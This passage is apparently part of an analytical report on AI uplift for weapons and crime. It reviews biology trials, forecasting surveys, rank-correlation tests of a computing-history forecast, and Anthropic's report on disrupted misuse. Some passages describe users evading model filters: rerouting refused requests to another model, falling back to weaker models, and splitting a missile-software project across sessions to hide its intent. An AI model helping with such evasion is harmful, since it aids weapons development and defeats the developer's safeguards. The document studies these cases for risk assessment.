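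*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on laboratory work. It reports a randomised trial run for the research group Active Site. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus. The trial used a virus that does not cause disease. Half the participants had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters against dangerous requests.

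Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is consistent with AI lowering the success rate by as much as 10 percentage points or raising it by as much as 7. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had earlier modelled a scenario in which AI lets an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make a dangerous virus. The trial suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 fell short of that, although eight weeks may be too short for a fair test.

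Hong and colleagues expected many more people to succeed than did. They planned the trial assuming that 19 percent would finish without AI and 40 percent with it, and a separate panel of specialists and forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. The low success rates cut the trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) to only 36 percent.

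There were some signs that AI helped. About 69 percent of the AI group learned to grow cells to the required standard, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who got that far was higher in the AI group. In an analysis they had not planned, they combined the results and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers that chance, to 2.62.

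*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered difficult written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent.

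Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87, but that margin applies to a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5 percent means odds of about 0.053 (0.05/0.95), and 17 percent means odds of about 0.205. The odds therefore rose about fourfold, while accuracy rose about three and a half times. This is still a large gain, and it would be substantial even at the low end of the margin.

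On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28 percent, novices without it 5 percent, and experts without it 22 percent. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts took. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores probably understate what they could do with more time.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people scored 53 percent with it and 58 percent without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for the task, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, AI would mainly have helped people find the right source. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others, but it suggests that uplift depends on how good people's other sources are.

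### Why results differ on screen and at the bench

The two studies used largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks, the people and the scoring.

The right answer completes a task on a computer, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out, often by hand and over several days. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement or what healthy cells look like. The novices who had the internet but no AI did better at growing cells than the researchers had expected. Specialists usually learn this from a mentor, but more than half of that group managed it without one. Tacit knowledge therefore seems to be a serious obstacle at some steps and a minor one at others.

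Novices also have trouble recognising a wrong answer. One task in the laboratory trial required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, and they often got this wrong. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about as often. An expert might have noticed the mistakes. Most biology tests use questions written by experts, which already contain the right technical terms, while a novice in a laboratory first has to work out what to ask.

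Many people did not use the models as well as they could have. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49 percent and the novices 25 percent. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Better training might help, but the evidence is mixed, because the people who used AI most were not clearly better at growing cells.

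Scoring also matters, because a test gives credit for each correct answer, while the main result of the laboratory trial counted only people who succeeded at all three core tasks. A single hard step can stop a whole project, so AI can help with nearly every step and still leave the number of people who finish about the same.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the same two studies and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The size of the gap is uncertain. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so the laboratory trial may understate how much AI can help a novice now. However, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the separate tasks into one project, none of which the trial required.

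### Safeguards and warnings

Governments and developers have acted on test results without waiting for proof of uplift. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI for the British government, reported that leading models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the models still struggled to complete a common DNA design task from start to finish. The institute also cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work.

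Bengio and colleagues note that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic, one of these developers, described its stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Zhang and colleagues report that novices in Anthropic's own trials did notably better with the model at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but criticise earlier trials for having as few as eight to ten participants.

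In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models, so it restricts a much wider range of biology questions on the strongest of them. Decisions like these show that developers could not rule out uplift, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of it.

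Some developers now compare a new model with existing ones instead of with no AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which a developer published in November 2026, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Each novice used either Beam or an older model, Kimi K3, and an expert graded the plans. The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. Such a trial measures marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds to that from existing models, so even a clear result would not show how much more either model helps than a search engine does.

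Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, also warned on 13 October 2026 that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He said that the feared outcome had not yet occurred, and that MI5 had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to study such risks. CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) describes the warning as covering a wide range of threats from states and terrorists. In his speech the previous year, McCallum had said that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for research on weapons (Paton Walsh, *'A new era'*, 2025). MI5 may have evidence that it can't publish, but outsiders can't judge from these speeches how much AI has helped anyone.

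### Specialised biological models

The trials tested general assistants. AI models that specialise in designing or analysing proteins and DNA are a separate concern because they mainly extend what trained people can do. None of the trials with novices measured this, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with experts.

The distinction may become less clear as assistants learn to operate specialised models. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that the combination may have abilities that testers miss when they examine each part alone. The combination could make misuse both easier to attempt and more sophisticated. Hong and colleagues similarly note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, a task on which the models in their trial often gave novices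 poor help.

People with some relevant training might gain most at first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. For example, a chemist moving into biology already knows how to work in a laboratory and may need only knowledge that an assistant can supply. Trials that recruit complete novices leave out such people.

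### What Anthropic found in biology

Anthropic's September report covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research with possible uses in weapons, and Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and they or their suppliers had hidden the users' locations. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

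The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. They had reached Claude through a reseller that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the reseller was back within days and arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped edit written material from the same research.

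In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, and the researcher used two of its weakest models for planning, data analysis and writing. Anthropic judged the help limited and mainly clerical.

In the other three cases, the filters stopped little or nothing. One user had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for research on how certain viruses evade the immune system, which took about an hour. Two other researchers worked on toxins, largely with medical aims. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass harm, but this work was on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. The company concluded that filters alone can't separate the two, and that it should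 offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has checked.

The report documents who asked for help, roughly what they asked for and what Claude provided, but it does not establish that any of the research was for a weapon. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Its suspicion rests partly on the institutions involved and on history. Many scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed that their work was defensive or basic research, so even an honest researcher may not know what a project is for.

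The amount of uplift also has to be inferred, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude. Writing a grant application in an hour saves time, but the experiments would take much longer. These scientists were trained and had laboratories, so the cases provide almost no evidence about novices.

The cases may not be typical either. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) goes further than this evidence, since no weapons effort came to light and much of the work went ahead. The article also quotes Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defense, who wants companies to give access only to trusted researchers because Russia, China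 and North Korea "continue to develop prohibited biological weapons". That could be a good reason for caution even if none of the five projects was part of such a programme.

### The missile case

The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude while working on three weapons programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles. The group used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software, and ran several copies at once with different jobs. Anthropic's filters blocked many of the requests but not all.

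The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, since members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that it could keep using without Claude.

Anthropic does not name the group, but CNN thinks the description points to the Houthis, an armed movement that Iran supports. Anthropic says it could see only a limited part of the programme, so the extent of the group's progress is uncertain. It also can't tell how long the same work would have taken human programmers, or whether the software contributed to the failure.

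The group hid its goals and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed them. Its intent is still much clearer than in the biology cases, because Anthropic could establish that the software was for weapons. This makes the case the best public example of observed use in any of the four domains. The report also covers military work in China and Russia on software for stopping torpedoes, controlling armed drones and attacking air defences. In these cases, the users already had expertise in the weapons and access to the hardware, so any uplift went to experts.

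This supports the forecast. Ballistics was one of the first uses of electronic computers, and missile work still involves a lot of calculation. Someone who had ranked these four domains by how much calculation they involve would have expected early misuse in missiles, and would have been right so far. The group's simulation software also fits the forecast, since simulating a flight is the kind of work people once did with desk calculators.

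But the Yemen group had long been able to buy more computing power than early missile designers ever had. It apparently lacked programmers, and Claude did their work, as it does for companies that make ordinary software. The report's other military cases also involve a lot of programming. AI relieved a shortage of know-how in a field that happened to have once lacked computing power. A forecaster could have made the same prediction for a better reason by asking which weapons projects contain the most software.

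One case is also a weak basis for ranking domains. An AI company can recognise guidance software fairly easily because users ask its model to write the code, but it may never notice someone who asks general questions about chemistry or uses a downloaded model. Anthropic reports that models are improving steadily on its simulated weapons tasks, but nobody appears to have published a controlled trial on missile work.

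### Chemistry and nuclear weapons

There is little public evidence about AI and chemical weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons. The tests show that the safeguards could fail, but they do not measure uplift, because the help might have been no better than a search engine's. EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned that rogue actors may use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. Her warning was about what could happen, and no public case was given to support it.

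The most useful results come from Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, who tested an unreleased model. Their 527 participants wrote plans for a chemical, biological or radiological attack (one that spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion) or for a nuclear smuggling operation. One group used the model from the start, a second had only a search engine, and a third began with the search engine and revised their plans with the model on a second day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

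The researchers counted the model as providing "material uplift" only if, on at least one measure, it improved both new and revised plans by at least a tenth of the scale and both improvements were statistically significant. The table also gives the share of AI-assisted plans in which specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level, and a cautious estimate of the chance that such plans would deliver the weapon or material.

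| Domain | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical and radiological results show that a test score is not enough to establish uplift. The model's instruction was about equally good in both domains, but it met the rule for uplift only in the radiological one. In chemistry, participants with a search engine may have found comparable information, or the instructions may not have been what limited their plans. The model improved practical aspects of some revised chemical plans, such as avoiding the police, but not enough to meet the rule. After the developers added safeguards, a repeat of the study found that the model no longer met the thresholds in the radiological domain either.

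The nuclear results come from participants planning how to obtain nuclear material and move it across a border, which involves hardly any physics and has little to do with designing a weapon. Because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret, the public can't tell whether AI would help with the calculations that governments once wanted fast computers for.

Even if AI did help, someone building a nuclear weapon would still need material such as enriched uranium, which a model can't supply and only a few countries can make. Help with the other steps would do little for someone who can't get this material, and much more for a government that already has it. Chemical weapons are an intermediate case, because their ingredients are easier to get than enriched uranium, but suppliers and governments watch for suspicious purchases of many of them.

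### Whether biology has more uplift or more testing

Researchers have studied AI uplift far more in biology than in chemistry, nuclear weapons or missiles. Gupta and colleagues observe that early controlled trials focused on biology, as did the two largest studies of novices in early 2026. This imbalance affects which risks the public hears about. If ten teams each test a domain where AI makes no difference, using the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will report a significant result. Ten careful studies will also find real but small effects that a single study would miss, while a domain that nobody studies will produce no alarming results.

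The fairest comparison uses the same model and the same rules in every domain. Gupta and colleagues did this and found the least uplift in biology of the four domains. This is good evidence that biology's prominence comes at least partly from testing. It isn't conclusive, because the study used one model and graded only written plans, and specialists may find biological plans harder to improve. The rule for finding uplift was also so strict that a domain could fail it and still have some uplift. Zhang and colleagues found that novices made large gains on biology questions, but nobody has published an equally thorough study of novices in chemistry or nuclear science.

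Developers and governments have good reasons to test biology first that don't depend on how much AI helps. An epidemic can spread far beyond the original attack, so even a small increase in its probability matters. Living things also reproduce, which makes biological material harder to control than uranium. The attention biology gets is therefore not evidence that AI gave wrongdoers real help there first.

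Attackers may also be using AI in areas that have had less testing. Evidence submitted to the UK Parliament lists four terrorist or extremist attacks in 2025 in which AI played some part in planning, preparation or radicalisation. The attackers used conventional means in all four.

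## How well the computing record forecasts the observed order

One way to score the whole forecast is to rank the domains by when computing entered them, rank them again by when someone first observed AI misuse in them, and measure how well the two rankings agree. When no domains share a rank, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of domains and d is the difference between a domain's two ranks.

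For illustration, the computing order might be nuclear weapons, cyberattack, chemistry, biology and fraud, and the order of observed misuse might be fraud, cyberattack, biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons and fraud each move four places, chemistry and biology each move one, and cyberattack stays second. The squared differences are 16, 16, 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 34. With five domains, n(n² − 1) is 120, so the rank correlation ρ is 1 − (6 × 34)/120, or −0.7. If these rankings were right, reversing the computing order would have given a better forecast.

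### Ranks from the evidence

The evidence changes several of these ranks. Social scientists used early computers more than life scientists did, so fraud should come before biology in the computing order. In the observed order, fraud and cyberattacks tie for first because reports of AI misuse in both date from early 2024. Biology comes third because of the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Chemistry and nuclear weapons tie for last because neither has a known case. Tied domains share the average of the ranks they occupy.

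| Domain | Computing rank | Misuse rank | d | d² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 4.5 | −3.5 | 12.25 |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chemistry | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| Fraud | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Biology | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 25, so the formula gives −0.25. The formula is only approximate when there are ties, and the exact value is −0.32.

Three choices behind the table are doubtful. Cyberattack would come first in computing's order if we dated it from the codebreaking of 1944, and last if we dated it from the break-ins of the 1980s. Biology would come before fraud if we ranked the two by first use instead of share of papers, since Kendrew's work on myoglobin came eight years before the first federal computer crime case. Nobody has established that the biologists in Anthropic's cases meant any harm, and without those cases biology would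 tie for last in the order of misuse.

These choices can combine in 12 ways, and ρ ranges from −0.95 to 0.29. It is negative in eight combinations, zero in three and positive in one. It is positive only if a forecaster counts codebreaking as cyberattack, puts fraud ahead of biology and disregards the biology cases.

Adding missiles improves the score slightly, raising ρ from −0.32 to −0.24. They belong near the top of the computing order, here in second place, because the US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate the paths of shells. The Yemen case puts them third in the order of misuse. The gain is small because nuclear weapons have as long a history of computing as missiles and still have no known case of AI misuse.

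The correlation is also weak at another level of evidence, harm attributed to AI. By that measure, fraud ranks first among the original five domains, cyberattack ranks second, and the other three tie for last, so ρ is −0.11.

### What five cases can settle

Five domains can be ordered in 120 ways. If computing's history were unrelated to misuse, each order would be equally likely, and a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance 2 times in 120, or 1.7 percent of the time. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect match lowers ρ to 0.9. Four orders give 0.9 and four give −0.9, so a result at least that strong would occur by chance 8.3 percent of the time. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is therefore significant at the usual 5 percent level. An unrelated order would give a value at least as far from zero as the illustrative −0.7 23 percent of the time.

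Someone who had predicted a positive correlation in advance, and would have ignored a negative one, could also accept a correlation of 0.9. That doesn't help here because most of the correlations are negative.

Ties make the test even harder to pass. With two pairs tied in the order of misuse, even the best possible ranking fails, because chance would produce a fit that strong, in either direction, 6.7 percent of the time. A moderate correlation of 0.5 would need about 17 domains to pass. A forecaster could reach 17 by dividing fraud into phishing, voice cloning and so on, but these would mostly rise and fall together and so add little independent evidence.

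The negative scores are a poor result for the forecast, which would need a clearly positive score to be worth using. However, they do not establish that late adopters of computing are the first to suffer AI misuse.

### Rival predictors

The same five cases can test other ways of ranking the domains. The table compares each ranking with the order of observed misuse, in which fraud and cyberattack tie for first and biology is third. An equals sign marks a tie.

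| Predictor | Predicted order | ρ |
|---|---|---:|
| Computing's order | Nuclear, cyber, chemistry, fraud, biology | −0.32 |
| Digital share | Cyber, fraud, biology = chemistry, nuclear | 0.89 |
| Data, including ordinary text | Cyber = fraud, biology = chemistry, nuclear | 0.92 |
| Data, scientific datasets first | Biology, chemistry, cyber, fraud, nuclear | 0 |
| Model test scores | Cyber = biology, then the other three level | 0.46 |
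| Attackers' incentives | Fraud, cyber, chemistry, biology, nuclear | 0.79 |

Digital share forecasts the order of the original five domains well, scoring 0.89. Adding missiles lowers the score to 0.67, because digital share would place them at the bottom with nuclear weapons.

How well data richness predicts the observed order depends on what counts as data. Fraud is among the richest domains if we include the ordinary text that language models learned from, because swindlers need to write the same kind of text. The fit is then excellent. Giving more weight to organised scientific datasets, such as the protein structures used to train AlphaFold, puts biology and chemistry first, and the fit disappears.

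Test scores forecast the order less well, mainly because they hardly apply to fraud. A developer who watched only the tests would have been well prepared for cyberattacks but missed the fraud.

A forecast based on incentives starts with who wants to do harm and which tools they prefer. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically favoured technologies that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke expect decentralised groups such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State to value tools that make attacks easier to plan and prepare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the think tank CSIS, lists propaganda and recruitment among the most likely uses. All three suggest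 that exotic weapons are a less likely early use of AI. Thieves have a simpler incentive because fraud and network intrusion make money, and people attempt both every day.

These scores overstate how well the rivals predict the order, however. Anyone who draws up the rankings now already knows which crimes came first, and this tends to bias small judgements about ties and definitions towards the known answer. Even an unbiased search can produce false successes if it tries enough predictors. An unrelated ranking of five domains has about a 12 percent chance of scoring 0.7 or higher, so someone who tried ten unrelated predictors would have a 71 percent chance of finding at least one that scored that high.

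Nearly all the success also comes from separating fraud and cyberattack from the three weapons domains. A predictor that ranked those two first and made no other distinction would score 0.91. Someone choosing two of the five domains at random would pick that pair one time in ten. Digital share and incentives both separate the same two groups, so these cases can't show which is the cause. Domains with a high digital share but few motivated attackers, or the reverse, could help distinguish the two explanations.

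### Order, speed and breadth

The history of computing is not equally useful for forecasting which domains come first, how soon misuse follows, and how widely it spreads.

The order in which the sciences adopted computing is the part of the record that applies least well to harmful uses of AI. The part that still applies is the rule that a tool spreads first where it supplies what people lack. This rule fits swindlers who wanted better letters and a missile group that wanted programmers. It is much harder to apply in advance than a list of dates, because someone has to find out what each kind of wrongdoer lacks.

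The history of computing is a better guide to the general pattern of delays than to their exact length. The sciences benefited within years of a computer's arrival, as Aldighieri and Malpassi found, and viruses followed personal computers by about five years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within 14 months, by January 2024, British officials judged that attackers of all kinds were using AI. People already owned the computers and internet connections, so they had much less to buy or learn. The first public report on the Yemen group's missile work came nearly four years after ChatGPT, so the delay was also longer where users needed expertise and equipment. A forecast of five years for every domain would have been too long for fraud and cyberattack and roughly right for missiles, although with only one missile case that may be luck.

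The computing record is best at forecasting how wide a range of harms AI will help with. Computers eventually reached every science and nearly every kind of crime, and AI is already helping with attacks outside the five ranked domains. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, who described using AI in combat and daily operations and said they had started years ago. These recollections don't measure how much AI helped, but a list of specialised weapons would have left the group out. Juelich also reports that in 2026 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to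 treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

The prediction of breadth is the least likely of the three to be wrong, but also the least useful for setting priorities, because it amounts to expecting some misuse in nearly every domain. It can also miss new kinds of harm. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. No list of crimes in 1940 included network intrusion, and AI may likewise make possible some harm that no ranking of existing domains includes.

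### Specialised models and trained users

The computing record might still predict expert uplift from specialised models, which depend on the data and programming skills that early adopters of computers tend to have. In principle, it should predict this better than novice uplift from assistants.

The computing record explains little about where AI has helped novices most. AI helped them much more with phishing emails than with laboratory work in biology, probably more because laboratory work is physical than because of when either field took up computers.

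There is hardly any evidence on experts using specialised models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on language models and specialised biological tools as separate dangers, and found both bodies of work immature and often speculative. The two best documented cases of AI helping trained users, the 2025 espionage campaign and the missile work in Yemen, involved Claude Code, a general agent, so they do not test whether past patterns of computing predict where specialised models help.

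*AI and Biological Risk*, a forecast of when AI would reach various thresholds, also put experts before novices. It held that AI could already help experts acquire and deploy biological weapons, and predicted that it would do the same for novices by late 2025. The laboratory trial and Gupta and colleagues' study of attack plans make the date for novices look too early, although neither rules out a smaller effect.

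### Forecasts with a known result

Past forecasts of terrorism give reason for caution about all of these methods. In a 2005 survey for US Senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), terrorists in the years after 11 September 2001 only experimented with crude, low-lethality weapons. A crude attack might have counted in the survey, but the mass killing that people feared did not happen.

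Small differences in wording can decide whether a forecast is right. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 132 forecasters responding to *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) gave a chance close to zero that language models would play an important part in a major cyberattack before 2025. They were right, but the same answer would have been badly wrong if the question had been whether attackers would use such models at all.

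The best test of expert judgement comes from the biology laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the forecasts of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The table gives the share of novices expected to complete the three core tasks. The median biosecurity expert's forecast fell between those of the two groups shown.

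| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and one trial can't establish that specialists are generally worse forecasters. But every group's median forecast was too high for both conditions, and every group expected AI to help.

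Learning the results changed the forecasters' views of the danger less than one might expect. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent in a repeat in 2030.

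### Forecasts still open

Surveys about biological risk mostly estimate its size, and they do not rank biology against other domains. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the survey that Righetti drew on, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Parry and colleagues found a smaller increase when they asked about people instead of models. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, their median forecast would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The questions differ in other ways, but novices' success in the laboratory would plausibly be better evidence than a model's test score, and forecasters evidently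 did not expect risk to rise in proportion to novices' skill.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62 percent chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the general public 35 percent. When forecasters had to choose among sources of harm, they most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked in a lower tier, alongside transport accidents.

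Like the observed order, this puts cyberattack near the front. It does not cover fraud, because a single fraud could hardly meet either threshold, although many small ones add up. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. Experts' median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, and many respondents named deception as a main cause.

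Other surveys are harder to use as rankings. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* describes a study by MIT researchers in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Of these, 18 received at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by late 2030. The definition of catastrophe includes more than a million deaths. If those 18 risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent likely. They overlap, so the implied probability is lower, but it is still hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which experts gave a much smaller event no more than about a one-in-four chance by 2031. With 18 risks above the same threshold, the list also does little to help a government decide which to address first.

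In October 2026 the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* made a more specific attempt. Stephen Casper, Juelich and their co-authors at the Harvard research centre end it with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI may occur. "Major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, as Casper explained in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

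Casper told Pazzanese that two things about such an event are fairly predictable. One is the domain, since companies and government institutes mainly worry about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. The other is the kind of model, which will probably be either one that anyone can download or a closed one with poor safeguards. The three domains reflect current testing and concern, not the history of computing, and they leave out nuclear weapons, which would come first in a forecast based on that history. Casper did not rank the domains in the interview, so an event in any of them would fit the prediction. If terrorists used AI to plan an ordinary bombing that killed 60 people, the attack would pass the threshold for a major event but fall outside all three domains. The prediction about models is easier to prove wrong, because an attack with a well-protected closed model would contradict it.
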